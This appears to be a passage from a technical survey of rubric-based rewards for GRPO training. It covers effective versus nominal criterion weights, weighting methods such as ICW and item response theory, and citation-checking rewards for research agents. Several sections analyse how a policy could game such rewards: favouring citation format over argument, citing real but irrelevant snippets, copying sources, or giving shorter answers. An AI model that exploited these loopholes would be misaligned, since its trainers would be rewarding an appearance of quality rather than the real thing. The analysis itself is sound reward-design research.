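| Style | 15 | 0.50 | 0.95 | −6.75 |
| Mechanics | 15 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −6.00 |
| Citation format | 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −8.00 |
| Total | 100 | 64.50 | 69.25 | −4.75 |

The polished essay wins even though argument and evidence make up 60% of the weight. Citation format has half the weight of evidence but affects the gap in total score twice as much, because the essays differ by 0.8 on format and only 0.2 on evidence.

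The well-argued essay loses partly because the verifier's scores for argument are so close together. If the two arguments had scored 0.9 and 0.3, that essay would have won by 7.25 points. Whether a citation follows the required format is easy to check, so the verifier gives scores near 0 or 1. Arguments may be harder to score, which would keep their scores near the middle.

The designer could also raise the weights on argument and evidence. The well-argued essay wins once the two are together worth more than about 66% of the points, if the other proportions stay the same. But another pair of essays would have a different threshold.

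A weighted sum also lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another. An essay with no argument but full marks for everything else would get 60 points, only 4.5 fewer than the well-argued one. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes testing for this weakness by finding the largest share of the score that a text can keep after failing one core criterion. If argument and evidence are the core criteria here, that share is 80%, for an essay with no evidence but full marks for everything else.

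For a policy in training, the difficulty of earning each point also matters. Correcting the citations in the well-argued essay would add 8 points, as much as raising its argument score from 0.8 to 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this point about medical answers. If a rubric gives the same points for correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care as for a reminder to drink water, the reward does not favour the decision, even though it takes clinical reasoning and the reminder takes almost no effort. The paper presents this as an argument about what the reward favours and does not claim to prove what training will do.

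### Nominal and effective weights

The weight that a rubric states for a criterion is its nominal weight. Its effective weight is the share of the variation in total scores that it actually accounts for. If essay $i$ gets mark $x_{ij}$ on criterion $j$, and the total is $T_i = \sum_j w_j x_{ij}$, then the effective weight of criterion $j$ is

$$e_j = \frac{w_j\,\text{Cov}(x_j, T)}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

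The variance $\text{Var}(T)$ measures how widely the totals spread, and the covariance $\text{Cov}(x_j,T)$ measures how far marks on the criterion rise and fall with the totals. The effective weights add up to 1. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to

$$e_j = \frac{w_j^2\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2}$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the marks on criterion $j$. Here is an invented rubric whose four criteria are uncorrelated.

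| Criterion | Nominal weight | Standard deviation of marks | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 60% | 0.05 | 26% |
| Style | 20% | 0.15 | 26% |
| Mechanics | 10% | 0.05 | 1% |
| Citation format | 10% | 0.40 | 47% |

Argument has six times the nominal weight of citation format, but its effective weight is only slightly more than half that of citation format. To give argument an effective weight of 60%, the designer would have to raise its nominal weight to about 75% and reduce the others in proportion.

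A low effective weight for argument is a fault when some essays argue better than others but the verifier gives them all similar marks. If the essays in a group argue equally well, argument shouldn't separate them. A criterion's effective weight also varies, because the spread of its marks changes from one prompt to the next and as the policy learns.

A criterion's effective weight can also be negative, which means that essays with higher totals tend to score lower on it. With only two essays, the effective weight is the criterion's share of the gap between their totals. In the earlier comparison, the polished essay leads by 4.75 points overall but trails by 12 on argument, so argument has an effective weight of about −253%. Citation format has an effective weight of +168%.

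#### A verifier's confidence as a hidden weight

Some graders use more than a yes or a no from the verifier. They take the probability it gives to each answer and compute a score

$$D = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

which is high when the verifier is confident that the text meets the criterion. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, showed that this confidence acts as an extra weight. They define a criterion's reward gain, $\Delta_k$, as the average score of texts that truly meet it minus the average score of texts that don't. The criterion then affects the expected reward in proportion to $w_k\Delta_k$. Suppose a verifier scores citation format at +8 or −8, and "answers the main objection" at +1 or −1, because it is much less sure. With equal weights, format counts eight times as much.

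On a dataset with true labels for each criterion, gains varied considerably. With Mistral-7B as the judge, they averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain, but the share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling equalizes the gains, but dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies their random error.

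Capping extreme scores worked better. The method finds a low and a high typical score in each group and moves any score outside that range to the nearer end, so no criterion can add more than a fixed amount to the gap between two texts. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, capping raised the share of correct rankings from 37.0% to 42.1% on a harder dataset, but only from 84.9% to 85.4% on the first one. Mistral-7B policies trained on the capped scores averaged 52.2 over three runs on WritingBench's automated grader, compared with 45.8 for uncapped scores and 43.3 before training.

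### What GRPO does with the totals

Because a rubric's total is a sum, so is the advantage that GRPO computes from it. *CompoWorld* (2026) writes it out by criterion, and leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j(x_{ij} - p_j)}{W\sigma_R}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if sample $i$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, $p_j$ is the share of the group that meets it, $W$ is the sum of the weights and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A criterion's effective weight within the group is therefore also its share of what drives the update.

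Suppose four essays differ only in format and get rewards of 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.65. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Format has an effective weight of 100% for that prompt, even if the rubric gives it 5%.

A criterion that every sample meets does not favor any sample over another, since $x_{ij} - p_j$ is $1 - 1 = 0$, and neither does a criterion that no sample meets. Such criteria are common. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) cites figures from another project, POW3R, which found that 17–26% of rubric criteria were saturated (apparently met by every sample) and 20–33% were dead (apparently met by none) under the current policy. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) looked at groups in which every sample got the same reward. The usual cause was a rubric whose criteria every sample had come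 to satisfy, and almost never one that rejected everything.

Saturation can favour argument. In the four-criterion example, citation format accounts for 47% of the variance. Once the policy formats every citation correctly, that share falls to zero, and argument and style account for about 49% each. So under fixed weights, the policy might first learn to format citations and then improve its arguments. This works only if the remaining differences in the verifier's argument scores reflect more than random error, and if the policy hasn't lost anything of value while perfecting its format.

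Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Plan-R1* (2025), which applies GRPO to planning routes for vehicles, treats the division as a hidden weight of $1/\sigma_R$ on each group. That weight is 40 for the four essays that differ only in format. Without the division, those essays would have advantages of −0.025 and +0.025, and the update for that prompt would be much smaller. But the effective weights inside the group would stay the same, so if citation format spreads a group's totals more than argument does, format still has more influence on the advantages.

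Normalizing each criterion separately does change the effective weights. *MO-GRPO* (2025) and *GDPO* (2026) do this, as *LongWriter-Zero* did with its rewards for writing, length and format. After this normalization, $K$ uncorrelated rewards with equal weights each have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the final advantage. In the four-criterion example, argument's effective weight would rise from 26% to 86% with the same nominal weights.

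Normalization should solve this problem if the small differences in the marks for argument reflect real differences in quality. If most of the 0.05 spread instead comes from the verifier scoring inconsistently, normalization amplifies that noise and the policy trains largely on it. *GDPO* also reports that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless of its weight. Rewarding the easy objective only when the text also meets the harder one worked better than giving the harder one more weight.

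### Why exact weights often matter little

Evidence has long suggested that the choice of weights hardly matters. The statistician Howard Wainer argued in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) that replacing estimated weights with equal ones usually reduces predictive accuracy only slightly. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made a similar case in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), with examples in which equal-weight formulas predicted outcomes such as students' later performance better than expert judges did. Choosing the right variables, and knowing whether more of each is better or worse, mattered more than the exact weights.

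The result depends heavily on positive correlations between the criteria. Suppose one rubric gives 60% of the weight to argument and 40% to form, while another reverses these weights. If marks for argument and form have equal spreads and a correlation of $\rho$, the correlation between the two rubrics' totals is

$$r = \frac{0.48 + 0.52\rho}{0.52 + 0.48\rho}$$

If marks follow a normal distribution, we can also calculate how often the two rubrics would rank a pair of essays in opposite orders.

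| Correlation between argument and form | Correlation between the two totals | Pairs of essays that the rubrics rank differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 4% |
| 0 | 0.92 | 13% |
| −0.5 | 0.79 | 21% |

In the German essays that Schipolowski and Böhme studied, content and style correlated at 0.79 or higher. Changing the weight on content from 40% to 60% would therefore hardly change the ranking of such essays.

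In *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026) asked 84 thesis supervisors to divide 100% among the criteria for each chapter of a thesis, and compared the answers with the weights in an automated grading system. The two sets of weights differed by 4.3 percentage points on average and by up to 16. The system gave more weight than the supervisors did to analytical skills such as synthesizing the literature, and less to framing the problem and finding relevant sources.

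Gursahaney and colleagues then put the supervisors' weights into the system and ran it on 80 theses. In the best version, the average gap between the system's chapter scores and the human ones fell only from 11.18% to 10.85%, which was not statistically significant. Two human supervisors differed from each other by 4.44%. Most of the disagreement must have come from something other than the weights, probably the marks for the individual criteria. However, none of these theses came from a model trained on the system's scores.

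Fan and colleagues also compared equal weights with importance weights supplied by a benchmark's designers. The importance weights raised the share of fully correct rankings in four of ten settings, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the correct ranking was based on how many criteria each text met, which already gives every criterion equal weight.

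#### Whether training preserves the correlation

Argument and form are correlated in student essays largely because students who read more, practise more or have more time tend to do better on both. GRPO compares 8 or 16 answers that one model wrote to the same prompt, so there are no such differences between writers. The correlation within a group may therefore be close to zero even if it is high across a classroom.

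The correlation between criteria could also become negative. Under a length limit, a policy that uses a paragraph for definitions and signposting has less room to answer an objection. Developers could find out how often this happens in essays by tracking the correlations between criteria during a training run. If the correlations fall, the case for ignoring the exact weights weakens.

Even with positive correlations, the case for equal weights covers only how well a total ranks or predicts, not which texts a policy will produce to raise it. Two sets of weights may rank today's essays almost identically and still reward very different kinds of changes.

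### A Korean audit of where the points come from

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, broke down the scores in a small Korean study. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature marked 30 argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. The rubric divided 100 points among 16 criteria, with 40 points for content, 10 for organization and 50 for expression. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points, 18.35 more than the students' 53.44.

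The total is a sum, so the differences on the individual criteria add up exactly to this lead. Spelling and standard usage contributed 4.72 points, and a suitably formal register contributed 3.47. Together, these two criteria of form accounted for 44.7% of the lead but only 15% of the available points. The models received the maximum mark for spelling in all 72 cases and for register in 70 of 72.

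On average, the students scored higher than the models for creative content, natural Korean phrasing and creative expression, which reduced the models' lead. But the readers agreed much less about these qualities. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of the three readers' average was 0.82 for the total, 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. One reader thought every model's phrasing was more natural than the students', and another thought the opposite.

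The models also led on all six of the other content criteria, which include the sufficiency and depth of the evidence and the treatment of counterarguments. These six contributed about 9.1 points, slightly more than the two formal criteria. Without spelling and register, the models would still have led by about 10 points, so the result does not show that good spelling beat good arguments.

For the same reason, changing the weights didn't change the main result. Park and Han tried equal weights for all 16 criteria, and then equal weights for content, organization and expression. The students' average remained the lowest both times, though the second scheme made Solar and Llama 3.1 swap places. This fits the case for equal weights, since one group led on most criteria and only the close comparisons depended on the rubric's details.

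The study has other limits, most of which Park and Han point out. Six student essays are too few to represent students in general, and two of them came from elementary schools, where spelling mistakes are expected. The models' lead fell from 24.75 points at that level to 8.63 at high school level. The readers helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each essay while marking it, so their suspicions may have influenced their marks. Expression accounts for half the points in the rubric, but 10 of 45 in the national framework on which the readers based it. Park and Han also stress that 44.7% is a share of the difference between two averages, not a share of the variance in scores.

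Spelling contributed more than any other criterion to the gap between students and models, yet all the models' essays got full marks for it. In a GRPO group made up only of such essays, spelling would have an effective weight of zero. An audit that compares a model with people can therefore identify different criteria from the ones that influence the model's training.

### Setting weights by comparing criteria

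Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, try to improve the nominal weights. In their example, every criterion counts equally, so an answer that names the wrong capital of France beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Their method, importance-aware criteria weighting (ICW), derives weights from an LLM's comparisons between criteria.

For each prompt, the model considers two criteria at a time and decides which should carry more weight. It makes every comparison twice, with the order swapped. The results go into a table, or matrix, in which

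$$a_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if criterion } i \text{ is more important both times} \\ 1/\alpha & \text{if criterion } j \text{ is more important both times} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and $\alpha$ is a fixed number greater than 1. The weights $w$ are the matrix's principal eigenvector, which is the solution to $Aw = \lambda_{\max}w$ with the largest $\lambda_{\max}$. In effect, each criterion gets credit for the comparisons it wins, and more credit for winning against a criterion that itself has a high weight. The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed this procedure in the 1970s to help people set priorities.

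If the model ranks three criteria, with argument first, evidence second and citation format third, their weights are 58%, 28% and 14% when $\alpha = 3$, and 49%, 31% and 20% when $\alpha = 2$. The model supplies only the order, and $\alpha$ determines how unequal the weights are, so ICW can't represent argument as slightly more important than evidence but vastly more important than format.

The comparisons may contradict one another, for example if the model ranks argument above evidence, evidence above format and format above argument. For $K$ criteria, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals $K$ when the comparisons are perfectly consistent, and it rises as the contradictions get worse. If $\lambda_{\max}$ exceeds a threshold, the model is shown its earlier judgements and reasons and makes all the comparisons again. ICW keeps the new set only if it is more consistent.

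#### Accuracy against equal weights and rival methods

Yang and colleagues tested ICW on six sets of paired answers with known preferences. All methods used the same criteria and the same yes-or-no verdicts, so only the weights differed. On RubricBench, a set of difficult pairs with expert-written rubrics, accuracy in picking the better answer was 77.1% with equal weights and 79.5% with ICW. The gains on the other five sets ranged from 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points.

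| Method on RubricBench | How it sets weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | The same for every criterion | 77.1% |
| AdaRubric | An LLM assigns them | 77.4% |
| Direct | An LLM assigns them all at once | 77.8% |
| RRD-WU | Lowers the weight of criteria that overlap | 78.0% |
| RACE-SC | Averages an LLM's repeated answers | 78.0% |
| Rubrics as Rewards | An LLM sorts criteria into importance levels | 78.2% |
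| ChasingTail | An LLM sorts criteria into importance levels | 78.2% |
| MAPLE | Several LLMs compare criteria in pairs | 78.2% |
| ICW | An LLM compares criteria in pairs and revises contradictions | 79.5% |

Asking a model to assign all the weights at once did slightly worse than equal weights on two of the six sets. The best competing method overall was RRD-WU, which ignores how important each criterion is and only prevents overlapping criteria from counting the same thing more than once. That may be useful for essays, where several criteria can describe a clear structure.

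Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. If they used the test pairs to choose them, the reported accuracies are somewhat too high. The risk is probably small for $\alpha$, because accuracy stayed about the same at every tested value of 2 or more. ICW's average on the four benchmarks in that check also stayed above RRD-WU's. Stricter consistency thresholds had a clearer effect, leading to more revisions and generally higher accuracy.

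The verifier can matter far more than the weights. On JudgeBench, a set of questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, accuracy with equal weights was 58.9% when GPT-4.1-mini was the verifier and 80.2% when Gemini 3.5 Flash was. ICW added only 2 to 3 points with either verifier. On a set of research questions, ICW slightly reduced accuracy with GPT-4.1-mini. Better weights can't help a rubric much if the verifier often misjudges whether a text meets the criteria.

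ICW also needs many comparisons when rubrics are long. A rubric with $K$ criteria needs $K(K-1)$ comparisons, or 380 for 20 criteria, and any revision doubles the number. However, a developer has to run them only once per prompt, no matter how many answers the policy writes.

#### Training with the new weights

Yang and colleagues used the weights as part of a GRPO reward to train three small policies on prompts from real conversations. They report both the ordinary and the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

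| Policy | Measure | Before training | Equal weights | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary win rate | 17.3% | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Adjusted for length | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary win rate | 27.8% | 40.3% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adjusted for length | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary win rate | 51.9% | 54.4% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Adjusted for length | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

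ICW did better than equal weights on every measure. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, training with equal weights raised the ordinary win rate by 12.5 points but the length-adjusted win rate by only 3.8. Training with ICW raised them by 15.0 and 7.6. For all three policies, a larger share of the gain remained after adjusting for length with ICW than with equal weights. This suggests that equal weights rewarded length more, perhaps because a longer answer can meet more of the minor criteria.

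These results call for some caution because GPT-4.1 both chose the weights and judged the final answers, so the policies may partly have learned to produce what it rates highly. The prompts were also general chat requests, not essays. On one of the other benchmarks, RACE-SC did slightly better than ICW for the smallest policy.

ICW also sets the weights before it processes any answers. It can give argument more weight than citation format, but it doesn't account for how widely the marks on each will spread. In the four-criterion example, argument had a nominal weight of 60% but an effective weight of only 26%.

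### Weights that change during training

Other methods adjust the weights to the policy's current answers. *RuACT* (2026) tests a simple version of the idea behind POW3R as a baseline. If a share $p_j$ of the group meets criterion $j$, the method multiplies the criterion's weight by

$$a_j = 1 + 2p_j(1-p_j)$$

A criterion that half the samples meet gets 1.5 times its usual weight, and one that all or none meet keeps its usual weight. This emphasizes criteria that separate the current samples, but those criteria already have the most influence, because the variance of a yes-or-no mark is also $p_j(1-p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the share of samples that meet criterion $j$. If half the samples have correctly formatted citations and nearly all pass a lenient test of argument, the method increases the influence of citation format.

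*MetaRubric* (2026) instead moves weight towards criteria that the policy still fails. It pools criteria of similar importance, because a single criterion for a single prompt provides too few errors to base a weight on, and adjusts each pool's weight after a separate round of grading. This would help argument if the grader records weak arguments as failures. If the grader accepts a one-line dismissal as an answer to the main objection, that criterion would appear mastered and lose weight.

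Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the weighted sum altogether. They draw on item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability from questions of different difficulty. Each criterion has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, and a text of quality $z$ meets it with probability

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

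where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The higher the discrimination, the more sharply the criterion separates good texts from poor ones. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the whole pattern of passes and failures, combined with an initial assumption that extreme values are unlikely. Two texts that each meet five criteria can therefore get different rewards. Under this model, no fixed set of weights can extract the most information at every level of quality once the criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination.

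A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the method met, on average, 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained with ordinary GRPO across four datasets, mostly in medicine and science. On the harder medical and science criteria, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. Yazdani and colleagues trained only one policy in each condition, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

The method also assumes that a response is more likely to meet each criterion as a single underlying quality rises. That is reasonable for a set of facts about chest pain. For an essay rubric that covers both argument and citation format, the method assumes that better-argued essays also have better-formatted citations. If the policy learns to format citations without arguing any better, the model can still treat correct formatting as evidence of a good essay.

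## Citations as a reward: format, presence and support

A grader that rewards citations can check more than their format. It can also look up the source and read it, which makes the points harder to earn. In a made-up example, an essay on free buses says, "When Eastford abolished fares, bus journeys rose by 30% (Hughes, 2021)." A grader could check five things about this sentence.

| Check | Question | What the grader needs | Cost |
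|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Is the citation well formed? | The text of the essay | A few lines of code |
| Existence | Did Hughes publish this? | A catalogue, a search engine or a record of the policy's searches | One lookup per source |
| Support | Does Hughes report the 30% rise? | The source itself | A download and a model call per cited statement |
| Relevance | Does the rise matter to the case for free buses? | The essay's whole argument | A model call that has to follow the reasoning |
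| Selection | Do other studies of free buses agree? | The literature that the essay left out | A new search and a judgement about what it finds |

A grader given only the text can check citation format reliably and can attempt to judge relevance. It has to rely on memory to judge whether the sources exist, support the claims and were well chosen. Memory may help with a famous paper but hardly helps with a report on a local bus service. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes citation mistakes among the errors that an LLM judge can identify. This is reasonable for missing or malformed citations, but to identify an invented one, the judge would need a lookup or the source material in its prompt.

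A citation can pass one check and fail another. Hughes may report the 30% rise exactly as quoted, but that is evidence about whether people would use free buses, and the essay may be about whether the town can afford them. Selection is the hardest to check because every citation can be sound on its own. An essay can cite three studies accurately and leave out ten that found no rise.

### Opening the sources

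Deep research agents search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave these agents 100 tasks written by experts in 22 fields and graded the reports on their citations and overall quality.

Their citation measure, FACT, checks support. A language model extracts each statement together with the web address cited for it and removes duplicates. Software downloads the page, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement. If the report on task $t$ has $u_t$ distinct pairs of statement and source, and $s_t$ of them pass, then over $T$ tasks

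$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{s_t}{u_t}, \qquad \text{effective citations} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$$

A report without any cited statements counts as 0% accurate. Du and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with human ones on 100 pairs of statement and source. The model's verdicts matched 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" ones. They used a cheaper model than for the quality scores because checking citations requires processing so much text. For example, a report with 111 supported statements and 81% accuracy has roughly 137 pairs to check.

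Their quality measure, RACE, scores comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. For each task, the judge writes criteria and weights, and scores the report alongside a reference report. If the weighted scores are $S$ for the report and $S_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, the final score is $S/(S+S_{\text{ref}})$, so a report as good as the reference gets 50%. Before judging, software strips the citation formatting, because long or complicated citations can distort the judge's scores. Du and colleagues don't report how large this effect was.

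RACE agreed with experts on 71.3% of pairs of reports, compared with 58.9% for a judge given a plain prompt. Removing all the weights barely changed agreement, which fell to 71.1%. Experts agreed with one another only 68.4% of the time, but RACE was compared with the average of three experts, which is an easier target.

The two measures can disagree sharply, as a selection of the results from April and May 2025 illustrates.

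| System | Quality (RACE) | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4% | 8.4 |

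Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonar Reasoning Pro got almost the same quality score, although Claude's citation accuracy was more than twice Sonar's. A reward based on the quality score alone would hardly have distinguished them. Some of Sonar's low accuracy may come from reports with no cited statements rather than from false citations.

For the four dedicated research agents, the cited page did not support between 10% and 22% of cited statements. Those statements may still have been true. These agents are well over a year old, and newer ones may cite more accurately.

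Neither citation measure would be a safe reward by itself, because neither assesses whether the cited material is relevant or well selected. A policy could raise its citation accuracy by citing only the statements that are easiest to support, and it could raise its number of effective citations by adding accurate but trivial citations.

### Grading references from the report alone

Rubrics often treat references as one group of criteria among several. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,593 human-written criteria for 101 research prompts, with 20 to 43 for each prompt. The criteria fall into six categories, including "Use of References", explicit requirements and synthesis of information. Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, and the judge gives a verdict of 1 (satisfied), 0.5 (partially satisfied) or 0 (not satisfied). A report's score is the weighted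 sum of these verdicts divided by the sum of the positive weights.

References have no fixed share of the score because the weights depend on the prompt. A weight of 4 or 5 marks a criterion as essential, and negative weights penalize faults such as factual errors or verbosity.

Sharma and colleagues intend the reference criteria to cover whether references are specific and relevant and whether they support the claims. But their judge receives only the report and one criterion, and is instructed to rely on what the report contains. It can check that a sentence giving a figure for bus journeys cites Hughes, but not that the figure appears in Hughes. Such a criterion can therefore test whether a citation is present and plausible, but it can test support only if the report quotes enough of the source.

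The systems failed criteria on references less often than criteria on synthesis or implicit requirements. They may be good at referencing, or the judge may have been unable to detect the faults that matter most.

Human raters and LLM judges agreed moderately well on the criteria as a whole. Macro F1, which balances missed and false detections for each verdict and averages over the verdicts, was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts but only 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was allowed. Relative to the number of criteria, disagreement was slightly more common on references and synthesis than elsewhere. Adding short examples to the criteria raised yes-or-no agreement by 1 to 3 percentage points, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by about 20 points.

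*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a benchmark of 21,400 research questions with about 7.5 criteria each. Its rubrics combine facts from published surveys with checks for specific citations. These checks can indirectly test how well a report selects sources, because it loses points for omitting an expected one. But they can also penalize a report that makes the same case from different sources.

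None of these benchmarks directly tests whether a judge rewards the mere appearance of evidence. Such a test would add invented or irrelevant references to a report, change nothing else, and measure the effect on its score. The nearest evidence is indirect. DeepResearch Bench gives nearly the same quality scores to two systems with very different citation accuracy, and the simulated reviewers in *LLM-REVal* gave high marks to papers whose results a model had made up. Both findings are consistent with judges crediting evidence that they can't check, but neither isolates the effect of a reference.

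### Citations in a training reward

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train DR Tulu, a research agent with 8 billion parameters, to write reports. The main reward comes from a rubric, scored with the same formula as in ResearchRubrics. Extra rewards cover citations, searching and output format.

The citation reward can check existence and support cheaply because the system stores every text snippet the policy retrieves under an ID. Checking whether a cited ID exists takes a lookup in that record, and checking support requires no new download. A language model splits the report into claims and gives each claim $c$ two marks. The first, $r(c)$, measures support: 1 for full, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. The second, $p(c)$, is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if not. An uncited claim gets $p(c)=1$, and $r(c)$ is 1 if it needs no citation and 0 if it does. The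 two marks combine into

$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}$$

which is 0 if both marks are 0. If $\bar f$ is the average over all claims and $V$ the share of cited IDs that exist in the record, with $V=0$ for a report without citations, the citation reward is

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\bar f + 0.4\,V$$

Shao and colleagues call $V$ a citation-format reward, but it is closer to an existence check. It can catch an invented ID, but not a real source that says nothing about the claim. Suppose four reports make ten claims each:

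| Report | $\bar f$ | $V$ | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims need citations and none has one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All claims cite real but irrelevant snippets | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Eight claims have full support, two cite snippets that don't support them | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| One claim has full support, nine are too obvious to need a citation | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Irrelevant citations receive 0.4 more reward than no citations, so a policy that can't yet find support still gains by citing something it has retrieved. The report with almost nothing new in it gets the highest reward because the formula has no term for how much the claims matter.

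The relevance mark adds little, because a source that supports a claim is almost always relevant to it, and $f(c)$ is 0 whenever the support mark is 0. The judge also reads all the snippets cited for a claim as one text, so a policy could attach four irrelevant snippets to a supporting one and probably still get full marks.

The separate format reward gives 0.5 for marking the final answer correctly, 0.3 for including at least one citation and 0.2 for making at least one search query. The citation part depends only on whether a citation is present, so a report with one citation gets the same 0.3 as a report with fifty.

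A policy can also earn a support reward by copying, since text pasted from a source is bound to match it. Shao and colleagues say their rubric can counter this. During training, a language model compares the policy's current answers and writes new criteria, including negative ones for faults such as copying to raise citation precision.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on ScholarQA-CS2, a science benchmark whose score includes citation quality, from 72.3 to 88.3. But the citation reward may have contributed little to this. Shao and colleagues continued one training run both with and without it and got comparable performance, so they conclude that the rubric reward was responsible for the gains. They had already trained the model to imitate reports with citations, so it may not have needed much further reward for citing.

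Their test on rare genetic diseases shows that a model can support what it writes and still miss facts that answer the question. The test has 47 expert-written questions, with separate scores for the facts recovered, support for the cited claims, whether the requested type of evidence is present, and whether the report relates its sources to one another. Systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro recovered more of the expected facts than DR Tulu, but DR Tulu remained competitive on the three measures of evidence.

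### When only supported claims count

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested a reward that covers only support. Their judge checks each sentence against a document supplied with the prompt, or against general knowledge if there is none. It doesn't look at citations, but it creates a similar incentive to a citation-accuracy reward, because the policy can't fail the check on a claim it leaves out.

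Two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, were trained with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document. The basic reward, $G$, is 0 if the answer contains even one unsupported or contradicted sentence and 1 otherwise.

For the content, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a list of points that a good answer to the prompt should cover, and a third model merged the lists. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage score is

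$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c < r_t \\[8pt] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c = r_t \text{ and } o_t>0 \\[8pt] 0.8 & \text{if } r_c = r_t \text{ and } o_t=0 \end{cases}$$

An answer that covers four of five required points scores 0.64, no matter how many optional points it adds. Covering the fifth raises the score to 0.8, and optional points count only after that.

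Some variants also use $F$, the number of supported sentences, and $R$, which is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model and 0 otherwise. In the results below, the first figure in each cell is for Qwen and the second for DeepSeek. "Fully supported" is the share of answers with $G=1$. Results on CL-bench, a benchmark scored with checklists, and on creative writing show how well the training transfers to other tasks.

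| Reward | Fully supported | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% / 20.6% | 0.46 / 0.36 | 16.0 / 19.4 | 12.6% / 6.4% | 20.8% / 4.6% |
| $G$ | 41.2% / 51.2% | 0.33 / 0.16 | 11.7 / 8.6 | 9.0% / 1.7% | 10.8% / 1.6% |
| $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1R$ | 30.8% / 49.6% | 0.42 / 0.22 | 19.9 / 8.9 | 13.1% / 2.5% | 20.6% / 2.4% |
| $0.5G + 0.5C$ | 25.8% / 49.9% | 0.48 / 0.46 | 23.0 / 17.3 | 13.5% / 7.5% | 18.0% / 2.8% |
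| $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R$ | 27.3% / 38.2% | 0.50 / 0.46 | 24.9 / 17.8 | 13.6% / 9.5% | 29.2% / 5.8% |
| $C$ | 9.7% / 14.9% | 0.55 / 0.53 | 36.0 / 34.5 | 15.9% / 9.2% | 37.6% / 5.6% |

Rewarding support alone roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the prompts required and made fewer factual claims. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues then added a penalty for very short answers, which prevented the most extreme cases.

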